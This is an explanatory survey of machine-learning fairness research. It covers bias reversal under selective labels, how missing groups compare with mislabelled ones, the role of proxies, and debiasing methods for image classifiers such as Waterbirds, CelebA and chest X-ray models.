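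In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that when a decision-maker selects the training cases, more bias against a group can make the resulting algorithm more favourable to that group, an effect they call bias reversal. The result applies when a developer trains the algorithm to predict the true outcome among the selected people. They assume that labels exist only for those people, that the decision-maker holds the disadvantaged group to a different threshold, and that the decision-maker can see something relevant that the records leave out.

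Suppose, for example, that police search pedestrians from two groups, A and B. Each group has 1,000 people, 16% of whom carry contraband. Officers can judge people's behaviour, but nobody records it. In each group, behaviour indicates a 40% chance of carrying contraband for 200 people, a 20% chance for 300, and a 4% chance for 500. Officers search someone in group A only if the chance is at least 30%, so they search 200 people in that group and find contraband on 80.

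An algorithm that knows only a person's group and the results of past searches will give every A a score of 40%. Its score for Bs depends on how biased the officers are:

| Officers search a B if the chance is at least | Bs searched | Found carrying | Score for Bs | Score for As |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no bias) | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 500 | 140 | 28% | 40% |
| 0% (search everyone) | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 40% |

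Biased officers search many Bs who have done nothing suspicious, and mostly find nothing. The algorithm learns that searching Bs is less productive. If the police then automated their searches and used the 30% threshold for everybody, they would search every A and, with either level of bias, no Bs.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let μ be the true average risk of people with certain recorded features, and let u be how much an officer's unrecorded impression of a person adds to or subtracts from μ. Officers search anyone whose u is at least some threshold T. The algorithm learns

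score = μ + average of u among people with u ≥ T

Bias against a group lowers T for that group, so the selection includes people with lower values of u. This lowers the average u among those selected, which lowers the score. In the example, μ is 16%, and the average u among searched Bs is 24 points without bias, 12 with moderate bias and zero if the officers search everyone.

An algorithm can be "favourable" to a group in this sense without being fair or accurate. When trained on searches by unbiased officers, the algorithm overestimates both groups' risk by 24 points. When trained on searches by the most biased officers, it estimates Bs' risk correctly but still overestimates As' risk by 24 points. On a balanced test, this second result appears as a disparity against As, the group the police treated better. Rambachan and Roth don't call any of these algorithms fair. They claim only that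 if the algorithm trained on biased searches is unfair to the disadvantaged group, one trained on unbiased searches would be at least as unfair to it.

The same thing can happen when bias produces fewer labels for a group. A manager who demands more from Bs hires fewer of them, but those hired are unusually good. An algorithm trained on employees' performance will then predict better performance for Bs than it would if the manager had been fair. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case in which judges set a higher bar for releasing African American defendants before trial. The African American defendants who are released are then less likely than released white defendants to miss court, and the algorithm learns this.

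The employer's file is different because it lost qualified Bs and kept the unqualified ones. A manager who sets a higher bar for Bs loses the weaker candidates first, as in Legast and colleagues' self-selection. Both are selection bias and may come from prejudice against Bs, but the first lowers group B's base rate in the records and the second raises it. An auditor who knows only that the selection was prejudiced can't tell the direction of the offset.

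### When the algorithm inherits the bias

Bias reversal depends on what developers train the algorithm to predict. Hiring algorithms are often trained to predict whether the manager hired someone. In some medical work, developers label untested patients as not having the disease. In the police example, the equivalent choices are to train on all 1,000 people in each group and predict either who was searched or who was both searched and found carrying.

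| Officers search a B if the chance is at least | Share of Bs searched | Share of Bs searched and found carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no bias) | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 0% (search everyone) | 100% | 16% |

The figures for As stay at 20% and 8%. The more biased the officers are, therefore, the riskier an algorithm trained on either label rates Bs, although the groups are identical. The officers' decisions are now part of the label, whereas in the first version they affected only whose labels the algorithm was trained on.

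Rambachan and Roth checked all three versions on New York police records with over 350,000 searches. They treated an officer's stated reason for a stop as the unrecorded information and simulated increasing bias by undoing some of the searches. As the bias grew, the algorithm placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among people searched, but more when it predicted either of the other two labels. The simulation shows that the theory works with real features and limited data, but because the researchers wrote the search rule, it doesn't show that real officers behave like the simulated ones.

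The result can fail under other conditions. If officers plant evidence on Bs or ignore it on As, the labels themselves are wrong. Prejudice that works through stereotypes rather than a different threshold may have other effects. If the developer removes the group column and the other features reveal the group only partly, the gap between the groups' average scores can move in either direction.

Employers may also have a financial reason to choose the label that inherits bias. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares two algorithms a firm could use. The first uses past hires to predict which applicants are qualified, and it reverses the bias. The second predicts whom a prejudiced manager would have hired, and it inherits the bias. The two are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. Below that level the firm does better with the first, and above it with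 the second, probably because a very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional members of the group, so their success makes ordinary applicants from the group look too promising. Jin's model leaves out competition between firms, which might change the result.

### What remains of "bias in, bias out"

The police example refutes the claim that biased decisions always produce an algorithm biased in the same direction. The officers, their prejudice and the pedestrians were the same in both tables, yet the algorithm favoured Bs in one and As in the other. The example is consistent with the view that the training distribution matters, since more bias changed the score for Bs under every label, and the algorithm was always the best possible predictor of what it was trained on. To predict which group a model will be prejudiced against, one has to know who is missing from the training data and what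 the label records, not only that the data came from prejudiced people.

Reversal may also be too weak to make an algorithm treat the groups equally. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studied bail in New York City, where courts assign defendants to judges roughly at random. Misconduct among defendants released by the most lenient judges indicates what detained defendants would have done if released. A conventional model trained only on released defendants still gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

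Arnold and colleagues traced this to the features. For example, among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction, which could reflect earlier bias in policing and prosecution. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it compares an algorithm only with the one that less biased judges' decisions would have produced. Such a gap would be hard to measure without random assignment or something similar, because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what one can still learn about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness from the selected labels alone.

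## Missing people compared with wrong labels

The employer's records could show a base rate of 20% for Bs either because qualified Bs are missing or because the manager mislabelled them. On a balanced test, wrong labels usually do more harm.

### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using eight combinations of data set and group attribute. In these data, a positive label is the outcome that helps the person, such as a good credit rating, a diagnosis that leads to treatment, or a record of not reoffending.

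The researchers distorted the data used for training and validation (checks during development) but not the test data. In one series of runs, they randomly removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In another, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They ran each version ten times, using logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for images. The regressions did not have group membership as an input. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, and the proxy score, which measures how well the other features predict group membership.

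| Data set and groups | Proxy score | No distortion | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, married and unmarried | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime, white and other | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin photographs, light and dark | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
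| German credit, over 25 and younger | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, white and black | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (US employment), white and other | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap only for the X-rays and for men and women in Adult. In Adult, removing 80% of the women raised the gap by just one point, so nearly all the increase came from removing the remaining 20%. This may be because Adult records some women as "wife", a category that almost never appears in training data containing only men.

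Removing unmarried people, the disadvantaged group, from the training data narrowed the gap between them and married people. Only 7% of the unmarried people in Adult have high incomes, compared with 45% of the married ones. A model trained without unmarried people can't learn their low base rate, and it correctly identified 37% of unmarried high earners, up from 29%. Legast and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left all males out of their skewed student records.

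Flipping labels did much more damage. Flipping all the women's positive X-ray labels cut the network's true positive rate for women from 44% to 3%, while the rate for men rose slightly.

Because the test sets were random samples of the original data, most had unequal base rates. In the Crime data, for example, the rates were 73% and 18%. The X-ray test set came closest to being balanced, with positive labels for 41% of men and 40% of women. The X-ray gap also started at 1 point, so nearly all of the final 48 points came from the flipped labels.

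This is good evidence that scarcity alone often matters less than people assume. It is weaker evidence that wrong labels are generally worse than missing people, because randomly removing people leaves a group's base rate unchanged, while flipping labels lowers it. A fairer comparison would lower the recorded base rate by the same amount with both methods.

### Why good evidence can't overcome wrong labels

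Suppose the manager marks a share f of the qualified Bs as unqualified, whatever their CVs are like. A model that fits these records exactly will predict

P(recorded as qualified | x, B) = (1 − f) × P(qualified | x, B)

The second probability can't exceed 1, so no B can score above 1 − f. If f is one half or more, no B can score above 0.5, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier rejects every B, however good their CV is.

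Missing people, unlike wrong labels, subtract a constant from the log-odds, which a strong enough CV can always outweigh. The work-test example, in which scores average +1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people, allows a comparison of the two at equal recorded base rates. Half the Bs are really qualified in every row.

| Recorded base rate of B | Qualified Bs removed | True positive rate, B | Qualified Bs mislabelled | True positive rate, B |
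|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 84% | None | 84% |
| 40% | 33% | 79% | 20% | 77% |
| 30% | 57% | 72% | 40% | 58% |
| 26% | 65% | 68% | 48% | 27% |
| 20% | 75% | 62% | 60% | 0% |

When the recorded base rate is 40%, missing people and wrong labels do about the same harm. When it is 20%, as in the employer's case, the classifier trained on records with missing people still picks 62% of qualified Bs, while the one trained on mislabelled records picks none. The first classifier gives a B with an outstanding test result of 3 a score of 99%, and the second gives the same B 40%.

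Stronger features don't help the classifier trained on mislabelled records. If the means were +2 and −2, it would still pick no qualified Bs, while the classifier trained on records with missing people would pick 95% of them.

When proxies were strong, the real classifiers behaved much as the formula predicts. After Ceccon and colleagues flipped 80% of the positive labels of unmarried people in the Adult dataset, a random forest identified almost none of the high earners in that group.

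A classifier trained on the mislabelled records still ranks Bs in the same order as one trained on correct labels, because every B's probability is multiplied by 0.4. An employer who knew that f was 60% could therefore lower the cut-off for Bs to 0.2 and again pick 84% of the qualified ones, but employers rarely know f. The ceiling depends on the manager mislabelling strong and weak candidates equally often. If he marked down only borderline Bs, the best ones would keep their correct labels and could still score above 0.5.

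### What proxies do to the harm

A classifier can apply a separate ceiling to Bs only if it can tell who they are. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain this with the law of total probability:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, A) × P(A | x) + P(y | x, B) × P(B | x)

A model without a group column learns the left-hand side, which is an average of the two groups' patterns, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each group. If the features identify the group perfectly, one weight is 1 and the other is 0, so only Bs get the pattern learned from the wrong labels. If the features carry no information about the group, the weights are the same for everyone.

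In the employer's example, with equal-sized groups and 60% of qualified Bs mislabelled, the results depend heavily on how reliable the proxy is.

| How often the proxy indicates the right group | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 84% | 0% | 84 points |
| 90% | 74% | 8% | 66 points |
| 75% | 71% | 53% | 18 points |
| 50% (no information) | 71% | 71% | 0 points |

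For a yes-or-no proxy like this one, the proxy score equals the share in the first column, so the rows are roughly comparable with the real data. Flipping all the positive labels widened the gap by at least 27 points in the four pairs with proxy scores above 0.9, but had little effect on it in COMPAS and Folktables, where the scores were below 0.7.

However, the gap between groups can also shrink because a model gets much worse for both. The COMPAS model correctly identified 85% of the white defendants and 68% of the black defendants who did not reoffend. When all the black defendants' positive labels were flipped, those figures fell to 22% and 7%, and the gap shrank by 2 points. A support vector classifier, another standard model, identified none of these defendants in either group, so its gap was zero.

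Proxies are probably not the whole explanation for Folktables. White people make up 89% of that data set, so flipping the other group's labels changes few records. Ceccon and colleagues tested proxies more directly by removing the features most closely linked to the group, one at a time, from Adult and Folktables. Label flips then widened the gap less. This supports their explanation, though the removed features may also have carried information about income or employment.

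Jones and colleagues tested the idea on eleven combinations of medical images and patient groups. They mislabelled 25% of one group's positive training cases and tested the models on the original labels. A network's score for identifying the group ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the score was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group but mostly not for the other. An auditor who only compares groups could therefore miss label bias when the images only weakly reveal the group.

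Leaving a group out of training might even be better than including it when proxies are strong and the group's labels are wrong. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, omitting that group gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairs. But most of these improvements were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest was for unmarried people, whose omission had also helped when the labels were correct. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the results as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. They suggest that developers with only a little reliable data on a group should use it for testing first.

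### Setting the cut-off on mislabelled cases

Developers often choose a cut-off using validation data, which can contain the same wrong labels as the training data. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, measured how much this matters for a network that classifies breast tissue as dense or not dense. They grouped about 192,000 mammograms by the machine's manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense. They also mislabelled patients in one of three random groups, which no network could tell apart.

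They set the cut-off so that the network flagged 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense", first with correct validation labels and then with wrong ones. The table gives the true positive rate for the mislabelled group.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Correct validation labels | Wrong validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
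| GE | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% |
| One random group | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% |

When the validation labels are wrong, some correctly flagged images of dense tissue count as false alarms. The developer then raises the cut-off to bring the false alarm rate back to 10%, and the network misses more real cases. The effect was largest for Hologic, whose images dominated the validation set. Correct validation labels almost solved the problem for Hologic but did little for Fujifilm and GE, because the Hologic images largely determined the single cut-off. In the random group, the harm spread evenly, and the other two groups' true positive rates also fell to 83%, although their labels were correct.

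This is convincing evidence that a small set of correct labels can be very valuable, even if used only to choose a cut-off. But the groups differed by machine, and Stanley and colleagues note that they have not yet tested whether the pattern holds for groups such as women or older people.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

Accurate labels can also cause harm if they measure the wrong thing. A well-known US health care algorithm used costs to stand in for illness, and health systems used its predictions to decide which patients should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to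 46.5%.

The labels recorded real costs, but those costs understated Black patients' illness because these patients had less access to care. A developer who tested the algorithm on more cost data would have found nothing wrong, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with signs of illness.

If the records contain a better target, the obvious remedy is to use it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) uses the same data to present a method for comparing possible targets. The researchers took a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, half Black and half white, and labelled them by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target.

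Sometimes a developer has no better target and can change only the features. Adding features normally improves predictions, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that when labels are biased, an extra feature can make a model better at predicting the recorded label and worse at predicting the outcome that matters. A strong proxy for group can have this effect because the model can use it to predict lower labels for the group whose recorded labels are biased downward.

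### Features that reveal less about gender

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) turns this observation into a method for choosing features. The researchers studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a similar amount from each woman's. They trained models on the altered scores.

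The first models used embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The embeddings left out any explicit gender column, but another model could predict gender from them with a score of 0.996. To measure the bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar signals. They showed that, for a model that fits the altered scores exactly, the advantage of the male version is

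advantage = advantage without label bias + 2b × D

where D is how much more likely the male version looks to come from a man. D was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1. Without label bias, the models slightly favoured the female versions, by 0.64 points. With b at 2.5, the formula gives the male version of the same application an advantage of about 3.9 points. When the researchers selected the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, this much bias left almost no women among them.

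Removing names, pronouns and other gender signals before computing the embeddings still left a proxy score of 0.81. The researchers therefore replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 things that admissions officers consider relevant, such as calculus grades, work experience and the strength of a reference. A language model rated each application on the rubric. Gender was much harder to predict from these ratings, with a proxy score of 0.62, and swapping the gender signals had almost no effect on the predictions. Of the methods the team tried, the rubric models also selected the most women and the applicants with the highest original scores.

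The embeddings predicted the altered scores more accurately than the rubric did, but the original scores less accurately. A developer who had only the altered scores would have chosen the worse model.

However, the test favoured the rubric. Isley and colleagues built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide, so it already contained most of what determined the "correct" scores. A rubric also can't remove bias attached to a legitimate feature. When the researchers added points for economics, business and engineering degrees, which more men than women had, the rubric models learned to reward those degrees too, and the quality of the selected class fell. Writing a rubric takes considerable expert time, and the evidence so far comes from one programme. Still, the results are a good reason not to give a model every available detail when people suspect the labels are wrong.

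### When missing people do matter

Leaving a group out of the training data can do serious harm when its features relate to the label differently. Suppose degrees show which As are qualified and work experience shows which Bs are. A model trained only on As learns to use degrees and ignore experience. If degrees don't predict which Bs are qualified, it will pick qualified and unqualified Bs at the same rate, even though the groups have equal base rates and every label is correct. Adding Bs to the training data would let the model learn to use work experience too.

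Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference with handwritten digits in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on different mixes of groups, keeping the total number of images the same. When the groups were red and green digits, leaving out one colour had almost no effect. When the groups were digits under five and over five, accuracy fell sharply for the missing group, since learning to label a 3 as odd doesn't help a network classify a 7.

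Leaving people out of the training data is not necessarily harmful, even when the data contains a strong proxy for their group. Colour identifies a digit's group perfectly, but a red 7 and a green 7 have the same shape, so a network could learn to recognise red 7s from green ones. If someone mislabelled most of the red digits, though, the network could use colour to learn a separate, wrong rule for them.

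To predict which missing groups will matter, Alloula and colleagues measured how differently a network represents two groups internally among cases with the same label, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if two models share this representation, changing the training mix can shift accuracy on either group by at most twice the largest such difference, plus any change in overall accuracy. This bound is loose, since the measured difference of 0.17 between the two groups of digits allows a change of 34 points.

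The measure was more useful for ranking groups. In medical images and online comments, larger internal differences went with greater sensitivity to the training mix. A group's share of the original training data did not reliably predict whether adding more of its members would help. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source, but a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it was trained on them. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average accuracy for the groups by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

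*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) found larger effects of gender balance in the same collection of chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used. The researchers trained networks on images of only men, only women or a mixture, keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. Networks trained on only one sex consistently did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone.

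Ceccon and colleagues also found a significant, though smaller, effect for these X-rays, so this result doesn't flatly contradict theirs. They measured true positive rates at a cut-off, while Larrazabal and colleagues measured how well the networks ranked patients. Ceccon and colleagues also used only one image per patient, following *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray …* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023). Some patients in the collection have more than 100 images, so a few people can strongly influence the results if all their images are used.

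Weng and colleagues used one image per patient and found that the sex ratio in training mattered for some diseases but did not fully explain the gaps. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, networks did better on men even when trained only on women. In a second collection of X-rays, the networks did better on women. Cropping out the breasts, which some researchers had blamed for obscuring the lungs, did not close the gap. A large gap appeared only when the researchers tested on the first collection, regardless of which collection they had used for training.

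Wrong labels may be part of the reason. A program extracted the diagnoses from doctors' written reports, and earlier work suggested it could misread "no change from previous" as "no finding". Performance improved considerably when Weng and colleagues chose an image with a recorded disease for each patient who had one, instead of a random image. They took this as evidence that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease, especially in the first collection. Ceccon and colleagues used the same collection, so some labels in their most nearly balanced test were probably wrong too.

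## Image classifiers trained on skewed data and tested on balanced data

In most image experiments, researchers don't give the network group labels, so if it treats groups differently, it must have learned to do so from the pixels. Images also make it easy to build a controlled test. A researcher can change only the background by pasting the same bird onto a lake or a forest, but can't change only an applicant's sex in this way.

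### Three standard tests

Coloured-digit datasets are based on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Researchers colour the digits so that colour predicts the label in the training set but not in the test set. For example, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) gave each digit its own colour in 95% of training images.

Networks trained on Waterbirds, the bird photographs mentioned earlier, classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues made the set in 2019 by pasting birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images but only 50% of test images.

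CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The network has to predict whether a person has blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the photographs than among the men.

In the terms used so far, "waterbird" or "blond" is the positive label, and the background or gender is the group. The training counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) give these base rates:

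| Group | Training images | Positive label | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land | 3,542 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Birds on water | 1,253 | 1,069 | 85% |
| Men | 68,261 | 1,387 | 2% |
| Women | 94,509 | 22,880 | 24% |

A model that fits these data exactly would give the same bird log-odds 5.89 higher on water than on land, over four times the employer's offset of 1.39. For hair colour, the offset between women and men is 2.73.

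The Waterbirds test set is balanced, since the background no longer predicts the bird. The usual CelebA test set is unbalanced, with 180 blond men and 9,767 women who aren't blond. Researchers therefore measure accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of label and group, and call the lowest result the worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on blond men, for example, is the true positive rate for men, which doesn't depend on how many men in the test are blond. With only 180 blond men, though, the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

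### Average and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training minimises the average error without accounting for groups. The table gives its results from three papers, including *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) and *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025). The figures in the first row probably come from older papers, so they are best treated as historical results.

| Source | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
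|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Gupta, Sethi and Sethi | 89.4% | 62.5% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Vitry and colleagues | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |

The CelebA results are much the same in all three, even though Gupta, Sethi and Sethi used a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The worst group is almost certainly blond men, who make up under 1% of the training images. Average accuracy can still be high because a classifier that never called a man blond would correctly label 98% of the men in the training data.

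The Waterbirds results vary more, partly because the networks and training methods differ. The averages may also not be comparable. If waterbirds are as common in the test as in training, each of the two smallest groups makes up about 12% of test images. With 72.6% accuracy in one of those groups and perfect accuracy everywhere else, the plain average over all test images would be 96.8%, below the older reported average of 97.3%. The older average was therefore probably weighted by each group's share of the training data, where mismatched backgrounds are rare.

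### From balanced to correlated training sets

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models, some with ordinary methods and some with methods designed to reduce bias. Their networks classified digits on blue or red backgrounds as even or odd. Half of the 50,000 training images showed even digits. The researchers set the share of blue backgrounds separately for even and odd digits, so they could either make blue backgrounds equally rare among both or link colour to the label. In the test set, half of the even digits and half of the odd digits had blue backgrounds.

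These are the results for an ordinary convolutional network, a standard type of image network:

| Training set | Even digits among blue / red | Accuracy, blue | Accuracy, red | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% / 50% | 96% | 96% | 1 point |
| 1% of digits blue | 50% / 50% | 95% | 97% | 1 point |
| 0.1% of digits blue | 50% / 50% | 88% | 97% | 7 points |
| Colour linked to label | 10% / 90% | 86% | 90% | 21 points |
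| Colour strongly linked to label | 1% / 99% | 62% | 50% | 88 points |

Reducing the number of blue digits did little harm until only about 50 were left. A link between colour and label did far more harm. In the last row, the network classified almost every red digit as even, including nearly all the odd ones. If anything, the table understates the problem, because Reddy and colleagues reported the best value of each measure across the settings they tried.

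The work-test model gives a rough estimate of the gaps an exact fit would produce. An accuracy of 96% on balanced data corresponds to means of +1.75 and −1.75. With the offsets from the last two rows, a model that fitted the training data exactly would have gaps of 12 and 33 points. The network's gaps were 21 and 88 points, so it relied on colour much more than the training base rates justified. Simplicity bias is a likely reason, since colour is easier to recognise than shape. In the last training set, only 500 of the 50,000 digits had the "wrong" colour, so the network could do very well in training while learning little about shape.

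Reddy and colleagues also added a small grey box to each image, on the left for 90% of even digits and 10% of odd ones. The network's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, but the selection rates for blue and red backgrounds stayed within 2 points of each other, so an auditor who compared only the colours would have missed the effect of the box. When the researchers compared images by box position, they found a disparity for most models, though it was smaller than the one produced by a link with the background colour.

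Another experiment kept blue digits at 0.1% but made the training set up to 1,000 times larger. The ordinary network hardly improved, which Reddy and colleagues took as evidence that the imbalance mattered more than the small number of blue digits. However, the original collection has only 70,000 digits, so the enlarged sets must have reused many of them. We can't tell from this result what would happen with data from more people.

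The same trends appeared in the Adult income data, with age as the group. When the training data linked youth to low income, the gap in true positive rates on a balanced test rose from 8 to 31 points. But this link was created by moving the age boundaries. The 8-point gap is between people aged 25 to 43 and everyone else, while the 31-point gap is between people under 30 and everyone else, so some of the increase may come from comparing different people.

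### What the network has learned

A network that misclassifies a waterbird pictured on land may still have learned what waterbirds look like. Most image classifiers have many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer that takes a weighted sum of them. The last layer works much like a logistic regression, so it can learn a base-rate offset by putting weight on background features.

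Kirichenko and colleagues found that the outputs for the bird and the background roughly add together. To test this, they kept all the earlier layers fixed and refitted only the last layer on images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. This recovered much of the lost worst-group accuracy, so the features must have contained useful information about the bird, and much of the fault lay in the last layer's weights.

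*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) also refits only the last layer, using features from a deliberately simple training setup. Depending on the setting, worst-group accuracy was 20% to 84% with ordinary training and averaged 63% to 95% with methods designed to protect the worst group. These ranges somewhat overstate accuracy because they exclude 33 of the 200 runs, all with very low worst-group accuracy. Even with those runs excluded, the low of 63% suggests that new last-layer weights can't always make up for poor features.

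The training data can also change the features a network learns. Reddy and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess the background colour from their convolutional network's features. It was right 56% of the time after balanced training, 85% when colour was linked to the label, and 100% when the link was strong. The same test on a simpler network's features gave 91% accuracy even after balanced training. How much group information the features contain therefore depends on the type of network as well as the data.

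### Removing a bias direction

If the network represents the background and the bird in different parts of its features, we could remove the background without retraining anything. The features are a list of hundreds of numbers for each image, which we can treat as a point in space. A direction in that space is a combination of those numbers, such as one that increases as an image looks more like open water.

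Gupta, Sethi and Sethi find such a direction by comparing averages. They take images with the same label, such as blond people, and subtract the average features of the rarer group from those of the more common one. The difference between blond women and blond men should mostly reflect gender. If r is this difference, scaled to length 1, and x is an image's features, they replace x with

x − (r · x) r

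Setting only the component of x along r to zero, with r taken from the best single layer, raised worst-group accuracy from 62.5% to 76.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 64.8% on CelebA.

Average accuracy rose on Waterbirds but fell slightly on CelebA, probably because the test sets differ. The background doesn't help predict the bird in the Waterbirds test, but gender still helps predict hair colour in the CelebA test, so ignoring gender lowers accuracy somewhat.

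The method needs group labels, and it can remove too much. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the task was to predict gender, and age was the source of bias. Removing a separate direction at every layer cut worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to about 50%, while removing a single direction raised it slightly. The separate directions presumably contained information that the network needed to recognise gender.

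Vitry and colleagues' method doesn't need group labels. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the images that the network assigns to a class into patches, and break the patches' features down into about ten recurring components, which they call concepts. One might respond to feathers and another to waves.
2. Take the images that the network got wrong and calculate how their features would have to change to move the prediction towards the right answer.
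3. Look for concepts that this change tends to add when the network has missed a member of the class, and to remove when it has wrongly put an image in the class. If the network needs to "see" waves before it recognises a waterbird, waves are probably a shortcut.
4. Remove those concepts from the features of new images.

On Waterbirds, the suspect concepts matched the backgrounds. An automatic labelling program described the landbird concepts with words such as "bamboo" and the waterbird concepts with words such as "wave" and "sea". Removing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts did not help, which is good evidence that the network used them.

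The evidence from CelebA is weaker. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but removing random concepts gave such varied results that it could easily match this gain. The suspect concepts mostly reflected hair length and shape and correlated only weakly with gender. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over many parts of a face, so a method that looks at small patches can't capture it as a single direction. It may find proxies such as long hair instead.

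### Chest X-rays and the sex of the patients

Medical images allow similar experiments with real groups. Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks did worse on the sex missing from their training data. Sex didn't predict disease in these experiments, so the networks had no base-rate offset to learn, and the drop must have another cause. The researchers believe the cause is structural differences between men's and women's images. They used 20 random splits of the data, with 48,568 images in each, and found the same tendency with three types of network and a second collection of X-rays.

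They measured how well the networks ranked images with a disease above images without it, using AUC, the same measure used for the proxy score. AUC can show whether a network can distinguish the two within a group, but it can't detect an offset, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change their order. The employer's hiring classifier, for example, has an AUC of 0.92 in both groups despite a 22-point gap in true positive rates.

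*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) repeats the design with foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many images. Researchers trained a new classifier on top of each one, using data from men, women or both. For two of the foundation models, the choice of training data made no significant difference to results on men. DINOv2, a general-purpose model, had no significant gaps for any group, but it also had the lowest median score. Extensive training in advance may make the sex ratio of the classifier's training data matter less, though a non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference.

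### Resampling the test patients

Hospital data are rarely balanced, so some researchers resample the test set before comparing groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) did this with two large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They repeatedly drew test images until the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and equal rates of disease.

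This matters especially for measures that depend on how common a disease is. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), for example, defines bias as a difference between groups in the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gets a larger area when a disease is more common, so two groups with different disease rates could have different areas even if the network ranked their images equally well.

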